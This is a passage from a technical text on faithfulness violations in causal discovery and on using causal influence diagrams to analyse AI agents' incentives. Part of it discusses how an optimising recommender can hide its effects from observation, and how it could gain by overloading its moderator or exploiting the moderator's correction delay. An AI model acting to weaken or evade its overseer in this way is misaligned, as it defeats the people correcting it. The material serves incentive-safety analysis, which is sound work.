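A larger cube usually helps, but not by much. If coefficients range from −2 to 2, λ/2 replaces λ in the lower bounds, and the bound for the ten-node bipartite graph is still above 0.99. Enlarging the cube can also bring in new surfaces. Lin and colleagues describe a four-node graph in which part of a surface lies outside the original cube. Once the cube is large enough to include it, this part crosses another part and creates singular points.

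A more basic problem is that sampling uniformly from a set of distributions has no definite meaning until one chooses how to parameterise them, as *Causal Inference* (2025) points out. For example, a uniform distribution over coefficients is not uniform over the correlations they produce. The percentages are best read as evidence that near-violations take up much of the space under an ordinary choice of parameters, not as estimates of how often they occur in practice.

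The theory also covers only linear Gaussian models with all noise variances fixed at 1. Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Since Faithfulness Fails*, looked for the same pattern in nonlinear systems, using small, randomly initialised neural networks as the causal functions. For each dataset, they estimated λ as the threshold on partial rank correlations that best distinguished d-separated pairs of variables from d-connected ones. For graphs with six nodes and an average of one neighbour each, only about half of the distributions were faithful at λ = 0.03, and 20% at λ = 0.1. However, a rank correlation can miss a relation that rises and then falls, so some dependencies may be stronger than they appear.

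The researchers then tested whether a low λ makes graphs harder to learn. They generated 90 datasets from five-node graphs and fitted a neural network for every variable and every possible set of parents. This let them score every possible graph, so errors could not come from an incomplete search. The method recovered 6 of the 90 graphs with 80 observations, 26 with 250, 34 with 2,500 and 35 with 8,000. Even with 8,000 observations, it got nearly a quarter of the edges wrong on average. The datasets that needed all 8,000 observations had an estimated λ below 0.05, while those that needed only 20 had an estimated λ of around 0.2.

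The violations therefore don't seem to be limited to linear models or the PC algorithm. But the experiment used random systems, so it doesn't show how common near-cancellation is in real ones.

### Weaker assumptions

One response is to use the conservative PC algorithm, which leaves an edge's direction undecided when its tests conflict. It requires strong faithfulness only for directly connected variables, but in the simulations this weaker requirement excluded almost as many models as the full one.

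In 2003, Zhang and Spirtes proposed another approach, the *k-Constraint*, which requires a partial correlation between two variables to be at least k times the strength of the arrow between them. This allows weak arrows but rules out strong arrows that produce very small correlations. Zhang and Spirtes suggest that social scientists implicitly assume something similar when they drop statistically insignificant variables from a regression and interpret the remaining coefficients causally.

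Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, weakened this further. *k-triangle-faithfulness* applies only to triangles, meaning three variables X, Y and Z that all have arrows between them. If e is the strength of the arrow between X and Z, the assumption is

$$|\rho_{XZ\cdot W}|\ \ge\ k\,|e|$$

for every set W that leaves open the path through Y. If Y is a collider on that path, these are the sets that contain Y, and otherwise they are the sets that don't.

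In the window example, suppose the direct effect on temperature is −0.5 after rescaling all variables to have a variance of 1. With k = 0.2, the correlation between window and temperature must be at least 0.1 in absolute value, so the heating cannot cancel the direct effect almost completely. If the direct effect were only 0.01, a correlation of 0.002 would be enough. In the three-node model, the assumption therefore restricts only how close a model can be to the curved surfaces and permits arbitrarily weak arrows.

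Trees, rings of four or more nodes and the bipartite graphs contain no triangles, so the assumption doesn't exclude any of their models. By contrast, λ-strong-faithfulness excludes more than 99.9% of the ten-node bipartite models at λ = 0.01.

Spirtes and Zhang get uniform consistency from this assumption by changing what counts as an error. Their method estimates the strengths of arrows and may answer "Unknown". It may also leave out an arrow whose true strength is close to zero. This standard suits incentive analysis fairly well, since missing a weak arrow usually means missing only a weak incentive. But a weak incentive can still determine what an agent does, as in the example of the recommender with nearly tied posts.

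The method needs more computation than the PC algorithm, and some of its tests have less power because they condition on larger sets. It also assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that no variable is almost completely determined by the others. Most importantly, it may return "Unknown" exactly where an analyst needs an answer. If every pair of variables has an arrow between them and nothing is known about their order, the data cannot determine the strength of any arrow. This is true of the three-node window model, so the method would avoid a false assurance about the window but wouldn't provide a diagram.

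Nobody has established how often k-triangle-faithfulness holds in practice, and Spirtes and Zhang say they don't know whether it is substantially more likely to hold than strong faithfulness. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of non-Gaussian Causal Effects Under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2021) extends the approach beyond Gaussian distributions but leaves open whether the extended approach can also allow hidden common causes.

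### Methods that avoid strong faithfulness

Penalised maximum likelihood scores whole graphs by how well they fit the data, with a penalty for each arrow, rather than testing independences one at a time. Its consistency guarantee for large, sparse graphs replaces strong faithfulness with a condition called permutation beta-min, a stronger form of the requirement that causal coefficients not be too small. According to Uhler and colleagues, researchers had verified this condition for simple time series in which each value depends on the previous one, but its general relation to strong faithfulness was an open problem.

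Pointwise consistency doesn't require even ordinary faithfulness. Boeken and colleagues describe a 2020 result in which Lin and Zhang constructed an algorithm that is consistent under a weaker condition called u-minimality. No algorithm is consistent for a strictly larger set of models. This guarantee is pointwise, so an analyst can't use it to determine how much data is enough. Boeken and colleagues conjecture that a general version of strong faithfulness would suffice for uniform consistency beyond the linear Gaussian case, given some regularity conditions.

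*Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) argues that the field has no principled way to choose between faithfulness and *covariance-faithfulness*, which concerns covariances instead of dependence in general. It argues that the two assumptions are equally untestable and shows that neither implies the other. In one of its examples, X₂ = N₁ + N₂ and X₃ = N₁ − N₂ + N₃, where the N terms are independent, have variance 1 and are not normally distributed. X₂ and X₃ are dependent, but their covariance is zero because the contributions of N₁ and N₂ cancel. A method that uses only covariances would miss the connection, but one that can detect other kinds of dependence might not.

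### When the causal order is known

Much of the difficulty disappears if the analyst knows the order in which the variables can affect one another. In the three-node model, knowing that the order is X₁, X₂, X₃ reduces the six relations to three. To find out whether the window directly affects the temperature, the analyst tests whether their covariance given the heating is zero. This covariance is proportional to a₁₃, so the route through the heating can't cancel the direct effect. Without the order, this test wouldn't be enough, because the heating might be a collider.

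Knowing the order of ten variables reduces the number of tests from 11,520 to 45, one for each pair. Each test checks whether the earlier variable helps to predict the later one, given all the other variables that precede the later one. For this case, Spirtes and Zhang prove that if every variable has a variance of 1 and keeps a variance of at least J once all the others are known, an arrow of strength b gives a partial correlation of at least |b|√J. With J = 0.25, an arrow of strength 0.1 gives a partial correlation of at least 0.05, whatever other routes connect the two variables.

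Weak arrows are still hard to detect, but near-cancellation no longer hides strong ones. The ten-node bipartite graph has 16 arrows. When their coefficients are drawn uniformly, at least one arrow is weaker than 0.01 about 15% of the time, while the graph violates λ-strong-faithfulness at the same threshold over 99.9% of the time.

Designers of AI systems often know most of the order of the variables. In the content recommender, the user's original opinions come first, followed by the choice of posts, the influenced opinions, and the clicks. The designers also choose the information links. They therefore seldom have to learn a diagram from scratch, the task for which the results on strong faithfulness are most discouraging.

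Knowing the order of the variables doesn't reveal hidden common causes, however. If an unrecorded news event changes both a user's opinions and their clicks, opinions and clicks will be correlated even if opinions have no effect on clicks. A hidden cause can also offset a real effect and make an arrow look absent. The order may also be unclear when variables influence each other faster than anyone measures them. A thermostat both responds to a room's temperature and changes it, so an hourly log doesn't show which changed first.

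## Controllers and optimisers that cancel effects on purpose

A thermostat is designed to keep a room's temperature independent of the weather, so its heating normally cancels the weather's effect. An argument that assumes randomly drawn parameters therefore gives little reason to think cancellation unlikely in such a system. Kennaway (2013) argues in *When causation does not imply correlation* that control systems, which actively hold some quantity near a target, routinely violate faithfulness. These systems are common in machines and living organisms.

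### A controller that hides its own effects

Kennaway's simplest controller has four variables that change over time. The reference R is the target, the perception P is the quantity to be controlled, the output O is the controller's action, and the disturbance D stands for every other influence on P. They obey

$$\frac{dO}{dt}=k(R-P),\qquad P=O+D$$

The controller raises its output while P is below the target and lowers it while P is above. It does not measure D. If D suddenly rises by one unit, P rises with it, and the error then shrinks in proportion to $e^{-kt}$ as the controller lowers its output. Kennaway sets the gain k to 100, so less than 1% of the error remains after 0.05 seconds.

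Kennaway simulated the controller for 1,000 seconds, holding R at zero while D varied smoothly and randomly on a timescale of about a second, much more slowly than the controller reacts.

| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and perception | yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and perception | yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and output | no, only through the perception | −0.999 |

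Over a run of this length, the correlation between two unrelated signals of this kind has a standard deviation of 0.023, so Kennaway treats anything below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. By that standard, no two directly linked signals are correlated, although signals with no direct link are almost perfectly correlated.

The first result follows from a general fact that Kennaway proves. With R = 0, the perception is proportional to the output's rate of change, and a quantity that stays within bounds has no long-run correlation with its own rate of change. The reason is that

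$$\int_0^T O\,\frac{dO}{dt}\,dt=\tfrac12\left(O(T)^2-O(0)^2\right)$$

which stays bounded however long the run, so its average over time goes to zero. Since P = O + D, the correlation between P and D must then equal the standard deviation of P divided by that of D. In the simulation D varied 23.2 times as much as P, and 1/23.2 is 0.043.

### Why more data does not help

These formulas explain why the pattern holds when the gain k changes. The correlation between output and perception is zero for every k, and the correlation between disturbance and perception shrinks as k grows, so the effects of a better controller are harder to detect from these correlations.

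If the true correlation is zero, more data will not reveal one. A much longer run could show that the correlation of 0.043 differs from zero, but it would still be tiny and would not reflect how strongly the disturbance acts on the perception.

The pattern does not hold if the controller's output also leaks away at a rate of a per second, so that dO/dt = k(R − P) − aO. The same averaging argument then gives a correlation between output and perception of −(a/k) times the ratio of their standard deviations. With a = 1 and k = 100, this is about −0.23, which in magnitude is well above Kennaway's threshold. The exact zero thus depends on perfect integration of the error, which engineers often aim for because it leaves no lasting error when the disturbance is constant.

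### Intervening and sampling faster

If an experimenter disconnects the controller, the perception will follow the disturbance one for one. Kennaway also describes a less invasive method from William Powers's work, the Test for the Controlled Variable. The experimenter pushes on something that ought to affect P. If P barely moves while some other variable moves to oppose the push, a controller is probably at work. The missing effect is evidence of a causal connection, but only for someone who already has reason to expect the effect.

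Without that knowledge, an experimenter can misread the result of an intervention. In one of Kennaway's examples, someone places a candle near a thermostat and the rest of the room gets colder, because the thermostat responds to the candle's warmth by turning down the heating.

One reply to Kennaway, correct in principle, is that the dependence reappears in a model that tracks the variables through time. With readings every thousandth of a second, perception has a correlation of −1 with the *change* in output over the next step. Output and perception also have a correlation of 1 given the disturbance, since P = O + D.

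But these relations are fragile when measurements are incomplete. Kennaway split the disturbance into a measured part and an unmeasured part that made up a tenth of its variance. The correlation between P and the sum of the output and the measured disturbance fell from 1 to 0.132, because the controller had made P's movements much smaller than those of the unmeasured part.

Sampling too slowly can remove all evidence that one variable depends on another. The current through a capacitor is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage across it. Kennaway generated a voltage that varied smoothly at random, with no correlation between values more than one time unit apart. In readings taken further apart than that, voltage and current looked like independent draws, even though the voltage completely determined the current, so no measure of dependence, however general, would detect the link.

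Observing the system before it settles is not enough either. Kennaway reduced the gain to 1 and made the disturbances ten times faster than the controller's response. The controller could no longer hold P steady, but output and perception were still uncorrelated. The reply that appeals to time-resolved data is therefore right about what a suitable model could recover, but recovering it requires fast, precise data and a method that relates each variable to changes in the others.

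### One graph for the response and another for the equilibrium

*Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) handles feedback by using one graph for a system while it is changing and another for the system once it has settled. The paper studies *perfect adaptation*, in which a variable responds to a lasting change but later returns to its original value. In a bath with a running tap, widening the drain makes water flow out faster at first. The water level then falls until outflow equals inflow again, so the final outflow doesn't depend on the size of the drain.

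The graph for the moving system has a path from drain size to outflow, but the graph for the equilibrium does not. Blom and Mooij prove that this combination implies perfect adaptation, provided that a path in the first graph always produces some temporary response. That condition is a kind of faithfulness assumption, and they conjecture that it holds for almost all parameters in a large class of systems.

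The equilibrium graph implies that drain size and outflow are independent, so their independence no longer violates faithfulness. But a graph that correctly represents the independences at equilibrium may have misleading arrows. For the bath, the arrows run from inflow to outflow to pressure to depth, whereas physically the depth of the water creates the pressure, which drives the outflow. Someone who read the learned arrows as causal would conclude that nobody could have an incentive to raise the water level in order to raise the pressure.

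Whether increasing the depth of the water in a bath raises the pressure depends on how the depth is increased. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (Mooij, 2026) compares several ways of fixing the depth. If the bath is cut down so that it overflows at a chosen height, the depth determines the pressure, but if a completely full bath is sealed at that height, the pressure still depends on the inflow and the drain. The instruction do(depth = x) is therefore ambiguous until we specify which physical mechanism to replace. The same problem affects incentive definitions, because they depend on what would happen if a variable took a different value.

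### Are such balances coincidences?

Philosophers have debated whether evolution and deliberate design make cancellation likely. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, compares unfaithful systems to rational numbers. Rational numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, but people encounter them constantly because nobody picks numbers at random from the real line.

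Andersen's main example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the water's saltiness varies greatly. Two ion pumps in their muscle cells together keep the overall ion concentration steady over a wide range of conditions. Slugs with badly matched pumps tended to die before reproducing, so natural selection favoured parameters that cancel. Because the balance holds across that range, small changes in the surroundings don't reveal the cancellation.

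An imperfect balance may be just as hard to detect. If a system recovers from a disturbance in 50 milliseconds and a researcher measures it every 500, the data will look as if the disturbance had no effect. Andersen argues that researchers could find the right moment to measure only if they already knew much of the causal structure they were looking for.

Nancy Cartwright and Kevin Hoover had earlier made a similar argument about policymakers. In an example from Daniel Steel, a city improves its roads, which leads people to drive faster. To keep traffic deaths from rising, the city deliberately hires just enough police to offset the effect, which makes deaths independent of road quality.

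Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, replies that these examples leave out variables that explain why the parameters match, and that a modeller should include them. In the city example, the missing variable is a decision that took the danger of faster driving into account. If the city could have decided differently, a model that includes the decision covers cases in which better roads do lead to more deaths. In the biological examples, the missing variable is selection, because researchers study only organisms that survived, and survival depends on how well the mechanisms match. Once the model includes the missing variable, faithfulness fails only if the effects cancel for *every* value of that variable.

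This is a good defence of faithfulness as a property of sufficiently complete models, but it helps an analyst only if the data include cases where the balance failed. Data on living slugs include no such cases, and neither do the records of an AI system whose overseers always corrected it. Weinberger accepts that researchers often lack the variables they need.

Weinberger also rejects the idea that cancellation must be rare when nothing coordinates it. Two coins that each land heads 90% of the time will probably both land heads, even when tossed independently. Likewise, parameters that vary independently can still be likely to cancel.

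### Using known deterministic relations

An analyst who knows that some variables are exact functions of others can avoid certain false alarms by using *D-separation* (with a capital D), a rule that Geiger, Verma and Pearl published in 1990. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 2013), a 1988 paper posted online in 2013, contains an earlier version.

The rule starts with the set Z of known variables and adds every deterministic node whose parents are all in the set. It repeats this until there is nothing left to add. Call the result det(Z). Two variables are D-separated given Z if they are d-separated given det(Z):

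$$X\perp_G^{D}Y\mid Z\iff X\perp_G Y\mid \det(Z)$$

Mooij proves that this formulation is equivalent to the original one.

For example, suppose the calorie system observes only the step count, and the distance computed from it determines both the system's reward and which badge appears on the user's screen. Ordinary d-separation leaves the path from badge through distance to reward open, so the badge might be worth observing. But the step count determines the distance, so D-separation closes the path and the badge has no value. *A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* (2013) describes a way to get the same answer by replacing each arrow out of a deterministic node that is not itself known with arrows from that node's parents.

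D-separation also corrects the false alarm about remembering past decisions. A decision settled in advance is a deterministic node with no parents. Every set of variables, even the empty set, determines it, so remembering it has no value.

The rule uses the fact that a node is a function of its parents, but not which function it is. It therefore can't detect that two effects cancel or that the distance also determines the steps. Boeken and colleagues note that it accounts for only part of the determinism in a network.

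### How an optimal policy hides its effect

An agent that optimises can produce the same pattern as Kennaway's controller. Suppose an outcome X is the sum of an outside influence W and the agent's decision D, and the agent wants X to be close to zero:

$$X=W+D,\qquad U=-X^2$$

The agent sees a signal S = W + N, where W and the error N are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Its best estimate of W is S/2, so its optimal decision is D = −S/2. The outcome X is then (W − N)/2, which is independent of D. An analyst with records of only D and X would conclude that the agent has no effect on X.

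The agent nevertheless has a control incentive on X. If S = 2, it chooses D = −1 and expects a utility of −0.5. If X instead took the value it would have had under D = 0, expected utility would be −1.5, so the agent's influence on X raises its expected utility by 1.

This independence results from optimisation, not from the particular numbers chosen. If any correlation remained between D and X, the agent could reduce its average squared error by scaling all its decisions slightly up or down, so an optimal policy must remove the correlation. If the variance of N rose to 3, the optimal decision would become −S/4, and D and X would again be independent. The measure-zero argument depends on the policy varying freely, like the other parameters, but optimisation adjusts the policy to fit them.

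Despite the cancellation, the outside influence still has a correlation of 0.71 with the outcome, because the agent can't observe the influence perfectly. If the agent sometimes adds a random amount to its decision, the decision and the outcome also become correlated. But a fully trained policy often has no such randomness, so its records can be less informative about its effects than those from early in training.

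### An overseer who offsets the agent

Another agent can also do the cancelling. Suppose a recommender can push users' opinions by an amount D between 0 and 10, and a moderator corrects this by showing them balancing material C. The net change in opinion is X = D + C. The recommender earns one click per unit of X, but the posts that push opinions are slightly less appealing in themselves, so

$$U=X-0.05D$$

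When the moderator corrects the push completely, C = −D and X is always zero. Giving X the value it would have had under another decision changes nothing, so the recommender has no control incentive on X. Its best choice is D = 0.

The graph still has a path from D through X to U, so the "no incentive" verdict depends only on the parameters. A diagram learned from data could also give this verdict, because X would stay at zero however much the recommender varied D.

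If the moderator corrects only a share s of the push, so that C = −sD, utility becomes (0.95 − s)D. The formal control incentive on X returns as soon as s drops below 1, because the decision affects X again. But the recommender's best choice stays at D = 0 until s falls below 0.95, when it jumps to D = 10. At s = 0.94, users' opinions therefore shift by 0.6, even though the moderator still corrects 94% of the push.

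Even if the moderator's correction is perfect, there is a control incentive on C, because utility would change if C took the value it would have had under another decision while D stayed the same. Suppose the recommender could give up one click to halve the correction, perhaps by flooding the moderator with other work. It could then choose D = 10 and get 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 clicks instead of none. The conclusion that it has no incentive to move opinions relied on the assumption that it couldn't affect s.

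A delay also breaks the balance. If the moderator corrects each push one round late, then in round t

$$X_t=D_t-D_{t-1}$$

A constant push has no lasting effect on opinions, but a recommender that starts at zero and pushes one unit harder each round keeps them shifted by one unit for ten rounds, until it can push no harder. Tests that held the push D constant and waited for opinions to settle would miss this shift, because the equilibrium looks safe.

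By contrast, if the recommender were rewarded for *predicted* clicks, which don't depend on X, the moderator could stop work entirely without creating an incentive to move opinions. A shift in the balance overturns a "no incentive" verdict that rests on balance, but not one that rests on a path missing from the graph of the underlying mechanisms. A path can be missing from an equilibrium graph merely because something, such as the water level in the bath, keeps adjusting to restore the balance.

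## Which errors in the diagram change the verdict

The theorems hold for every choice of parameters, but only for the given graph. Researchers often treat the strengths of effects as uncertain and the arrows as known. For example, *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models people who are unsure how strongly one feature affects another but who know which arrows exist. If the arrows are uncertain, the graphical criteria show which mistakes matter, and this depends mainly on whether the mistaken arrow points into the decision.

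### Arrows that do not point into the decision

If the modeller's diagram is missing one arrow but is otherwise correct, and that arrow either joins two non-decision nodes or leaves the decision, the modeller can wrongly conclude that there is no incentive when the true graph admits one. The omission can't make the modeller find an incentive that the true graph rules out. This holds for all three incentives.

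The argument is shortest for instrumental control incentives. The criterion requires a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. An extra arrow may complete such a path, but it can't break an existing one.

For value of information, the criterion requires an active path from X to a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and the other observations. The extra arrow doesn't point into the decision, so this set of known variables stays the same. Any active path stays active, because its non-colliders are still unknown and any collider that had a known descendant still has one. The set of utility nodes downstream of the decision can only grow. But if the extra arrow puts X itself downstream of the decision, the value of information of X is no longer defined.

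An arrow out of the decision can affect value of information only by letting the decision influence a utility node it couldn't influence before. The arrow can't carry information, because any path that uses it passes through the decision and is blocked there, since the decision is known.

The criterion for a response incentive is a directed path from X to the decision in the minimal reduction. Adding the extra arrow keeps every requisite observation requisite, by the same argument as for value of information. The new minimal reduction therefore contains everything in the old one, including any path from X to the decision.

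A modeller who is unsure whether such an arrow exists can therefore draw it, provided it creates no cycle, and still trust every "no" that remains, because a superfluous arrow can only cause false alarms. When designers want the incentive, it is safer to leave doubtful arrows out. If they draw a doubtful arrow from the overseer's command to something the system observes, the diagram may allow a response incentive that the real system can't have.

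### Information links

Unlike other arrows, an arrow into the decision changes what counts as known. Knowing one more variable can block a path at a chain or fork, or open one at a collider, so leaving out such an arrow can make a verdict about information wrong in either direction.

In the grade predictor example, seeing the applicant's high school closes the chain that could make race worth observing. A modeller who forgot the link from high school to the predictor would wrongly conclude that observing race might have value.

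Observing a collider can make one of its causes useful for estimating another. Suppose a fitness tracker's step count is W = T + X, where T is the user's physical activity and X is the tracker's error. T and X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A system has to estimate T, and its utility is minus the squared error. If it doesn't see the step count, its best estimate is 0, its expected utility is −1, and learning the tracker's error wouldn't help. If it does see the step count, its expected utility is −0.5, and learning the tracker's error as well would raise this to 0. A diagram that omits the link from step count to decision would therefore wrongly imply that knowing the tracker's error has no value, when its value is 0.5.

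A missing link can also make the diagram wrongly rule out a response incentive or wrongly admit one. If the modeller forgets the link from the high school to the predictor, the diagram rules out the response incentive on race that the true graph admits. Suppose instead that the diagram of the calorie system includes the link from the distance estimate but omits the one from the step count. The distance estimate then looks requisite, so the diagram admits a response incentive on it. Once the modeller adds the missing link, the distance estimate is redundant and the response incentive disappears.

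Errors in the arrows into a decision don't affect the verdict on control incentives, because a directed path that starts at the decision can't use one of those arrows without forming a cycle. In a system with several decisions, this applies only to arrows into the decision being analyzed. Arrows into later decisions count as ordinary arrows.

| Missing arrow | Value of information | Response incentive | Instrumental control incentive |
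|---|---|---|---|
| Between two non-decision nodes | "no" may be wrong | "no" may be wrong | "no" may be wrong |
| Out of the decision | "no" may be wrong | "no" may be wrong | "no" may be wrong |
| Into the decision | either verdict may be wrong | either verdict may be wrong | no effect |

The same holds for a superfluous arrow, with "no" and "possible" swapped. A reversed arrow is one missing arrow plus one superfluous one, so it can change a verdict in either direction.

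### The redesigned recommender's critical arrow

The proposed fix for the content recommender was to reward predicted clicks instead of actual ones. Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *PyCID*, write out the arrows of the redesigned diagram as code. There are six:

- original opinions → model of opinions
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- model of opinions → posts
- model of opinions → predicted clicks
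- posts → influenced opinions
- posts → predicted clicks

The five nodes form ten pairs, so four pairs have no arrow. For three of these pairs, only one direction avoids a cycle. For the fourth, both directions avoid a cycle, but an arrow from predicted clicks to influenced opinions would start at the utility node, which can't have outgoing arrows. So four arrows could be added, one for each pair.

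| Added arrow | What it could mean | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinions → posts | The system observes the user's opinions directly | nothing |
| Original opinions → predicted clicks | The click predictor has information about the user that the opinion model lacks | original opinions may be worth observing |
| Model of opinions → influenced opinions | The site tells users what it thinks they believe | nothing |
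| Influenced opinions → predicted clicks | The click predictor uses data about the user from after the posts | the system may have an incentive to control opinions, and original opinions may be worth observing |

Only the arrow from influenced opinions to predicted clicks restores the control incentive, because it completes the path from posts through influenced opinions to reward. The arrow might belong in the diagram if the company calculated predicted clicks at the end of a session from the user's behaviour during that session. The reward would still be a prediction made by a separate model, but the system could raise it by changing the user's opinions.

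In Carey's version of the fix, the reward is the number of clicks the user *would* give after seeing inert posts that leave opinions unchanged. This removes the incentive by definition, but nobody can observe such clicks, because real users act on the opinions they actually have. The designers must estimate them, and an estimate based on influenced users puts the critical arrow back in the diagram. Carey cites 2022 work by Carroll and colleagues showing that, under certain assumptions, designers can infer these clicks from gradual shifts in a user's behaviour over long sequences of interaction.

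### Retraining the click model

The six-arrow diagram covers one round of recommendations. Suppose the company retrains its opinion model after each round, using data from users who have already seen the posts. Showing this in the diagram would require an arrow from influenced opinions back to the model. The model affects the posts and the posts affect opinions, so that arrow would complete a cycle, which the diagram can't contain. The modeller therefore can't include retraining in a single-round diagram, even if they know about it.

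The solution is to draw a separate copy of each variable for each round. Let $P_t$ be the posts in round t, $I_t$ the opinions they produce, $M_t$ the model, and $\hat C_t$ the predicted clicks. Retraining adds an arrow from $I_1$ to $M_2$, which completes the path

$$P_1\to I_1\to M_2\to \hat C_2$$

No arrow runs from influenced opinions to predicted clicks in the same round, so each round looks safe on its own. But if the system's utility includes the second round, the graph admits an incentive to control opinions in the first.

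For example, suppose a neutral post always has 0.5 predicted clicks. A polarising post has 0.4 if the model describes the user as neutral and 0.9 if it describes the user as polarised. The user starts neutral and adopts whatever opinion the first posts promote. The system maximises total predicted clicks over two rounds.

If the company never retrains the model, the best plan is to show neutral posts twice, for a total of 1.0 clicks. If it retrains the model after the first round, the best plan is to show polarising posts twice, for a total of 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. The system gives up 0.1 clicks in the first round to raise the user's predicted clicks in the second. If the first posts were still polarising but left the user neutral, the retrained model would represent the user as neutral, the system would switch to neutral posts, and the total would fall to 0.9. The control incentive on first-round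 opinions is therefore worth 1.3 − 0.9 = 0.4.

A system that maximised only the current round's predicted clicks would show neutral posts both times. Designers could therefore remove the incentive by having the system ignore later rounds, although training may not produce a system that does this. They could also keep the model fixed, or retrain it only on users the recommender has not influenced.

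This last option makes Everitt and colleagues' suggestion harder to carry out than it first appears. Training the click model on posts offered individually removes the influence of other posts in the same batch, but a user who has spent a year on the site has already been influenced by it before the experiment begins.

### Diagrams that fit the same data

Records of an agent's behaviour don't always show which diagram is right. Carey gives two pairs of models. Within each pair, the variables have the same joint distribution under every policy, but the diagrams imply different incentives.

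In one pair of models, the decision D is 0 or 1 and W always copies it. Utility is either U = W + D, with an arrow from W to U, or U = 2D, with no such arrow. Both give U = 2D whatever the agent does, so the two models produce identical records. The optimal decision is D = 1, which gives a utility of 2. If D stayed at 1 but W took the value it would have had under D = 0, utility would fall to 1 in the model with the arrow and stay at 2 in the model without it. The agent therefore has a control incentive on W only in the model with the arrow.

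If D is the choice of posts, W the user's opinion and U the number of clicks, the records can't show whether users click because their opinions changed or because they like the posts. To find out, an experimenter would have to change opinions without changing the posts. This ambiguity depends on W being an exact copy of D. If opinions sometimes failed to follow the posts, clicks in those cases would show whether opinions affect clicks, assuming no hidden common cause.

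The other pair differs in the direction of an arrow. The agent observes W, which affects utility, and W is linked to another variable, Y. In one diagram Y causes W, and in the other W causes Y. If both variables are fair coin flips that agree nine times out of ten, their joint distribution is the same in both diagrams, so imperfect copying doesn't help tell the diagrams apart.

With Carey's utility function, U = W + D, the agent should choose D = 1 whatever it observes, so neither model has a response incentive, although the diagram in which Y causes W admits one. If utility is instead 1 when D matches W and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy is to copy W. Y then has a response incentive if it causes W, because changing Y can change W and so the decision. If W causes Y, changing Y has no effect on the decision.

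Suppose the grade predictor uses an applicant's high school, and an auditor wants to know whether the predictor responds to neighbourhood. If families attend whichever school is nearest, neighbourhood causes high school, and the graph admits a response incentive on neighbourhood. If families choose a school and then move close to it, the arrow points the other way and there is no such incentive, even though the correlation between school and neighbourhood could be identical.

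Value of information is an exception. Everitt and colleagues note that their results on it don't require the diagram to be causal, because the value of observing a variable depends only on its joint distribution with the other variables under each policy. In both versions of the school example, neighbourhood adds nothing once the predictor knows the school. An analyst who cares only about what an agent would benefit from observing can therefore leave some arrows undirected.

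### Designing incentives requires causal knowledge

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) proves a related result about people who respond to a decision rule. In its example, a software company screens job applicants with a classifier that uses their open-source contributions as one input. Applicants who learn this will contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the classifier encourages improvement. If skill leads to contributions but not the reverse, it encourages *gaming*, meaning applicants raise their score without becoming more skilled.

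Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a classifier f produces as the change in the average outcome Y after people respond:

$$I(f)=\mathbb{E}[Y\text{ after people respond to }f]-\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

The designer must find a classifier for which this is positive, or report that none exists. The designer knows the joint distribution of features and outcome and what it costs people to change each feature.

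The theorem shows that anyone who could always solve this design task could work out the direction of every arrow in a causal graph. Suppose two variables A and B are linked in an unknown direction. Treat B as the outcome, and set the costs so that people can change A for free but would lose by changing anything else. If A causes B, some classifier encourages people to change A in a way that raises B, so the solver will find one. If B causes A, no change to A can affect B, so the solver must report failure. Repeating this for each link reveals all the directions. Observational data can't generally determine these directions, so such data can't be enough to solve the design task either.

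The proof assumes that whenever A causes B, some change to A raises B on average. Miller and colleagues show that this holds when the distribution is faithful and each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. The assumption fails if B = εA, where ε is independent of A and averages zero, because A then affects how widely B varies but not its average.

Knowing the arrows isn't enough to reach a verdict, which also depends on how hard the variables are to change. Miller and colleagues describe a case in which X causes Y, Y causes Z, and the classifier uses only Z. Changing Z can't affect Y, so the classifier seems to encourage only gaming. But if changing X and Z together is easier than changing Z alone, people will change both, and Y will improve.

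In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt and colleagues cite this theorem as evidence that analysts can infer some incentives only from a causal model. They leave open which other incentives this applies to. Carey's pairs show that it also applies to response and control incentives, at least when the available evidence is the agent's behaviour under different policies. The two models in each pair produce the same evidence but different incentives, so no method that uses only this evidence can be right about both.

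Miller and colleagues stress that theirs is not in itself a hardness result, since experiments can supply the missing knowledge. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) uses such experiments for linear models. The decision-maker tries a series of decision rules and observes how people respond. This works because each new rule leads people to change their own features, which amounts to intervening on them. Trying different posts doesn't have the same effect in Carey's first pair, because posts and opinions always change together.

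### Hidden common causes

The diagrams assume independent noise terms, so a common cause that the modeller leaves out is an error in the graph. To correct it, the modeller adds a node with arrows to each variable the common cause affects. If none of these arrows points into the decision, the earlier argument applies, and the correction can only turn "no" into "possible". The correction doesn't affect control incentives, because a node with no parents can't be on a directed path from the decision.

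For the grade predictor, suppose parental wealth affects both a student's high school and their grades. The diagram then contains the path race → high school ← wealth → grade. The high school is a collider on this path, and the predictor observes it, so the path is open. Race may therefore be worth observing, although the published diagram rules this out.

Suppose students attend a selective school if they belong to a favoured group or have wealthy parents, and each is independently true of half of all applicants. At that school, every student outside the group has wealthy parents, but only half of those in the group do. A predictor that is given a student's school can therefore use group membership to estimate wealth, and wealth to estimate the grade. Gender remains irrelevant because the new arrows don't connect it to the grade.

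A hidden cause is more troublesome when it affects the decision as well as the environment. It is in effect an observation missing from the diagram, such as a forgotten data field that records when an applicant submitted the form. Adding it to the diagram can change verdicts about information in either direction.

### Merging variables

Modellers also choose how finely to divide the world into nodes, and merging two variables can change a verdict even if every remaining arrow is accurate.

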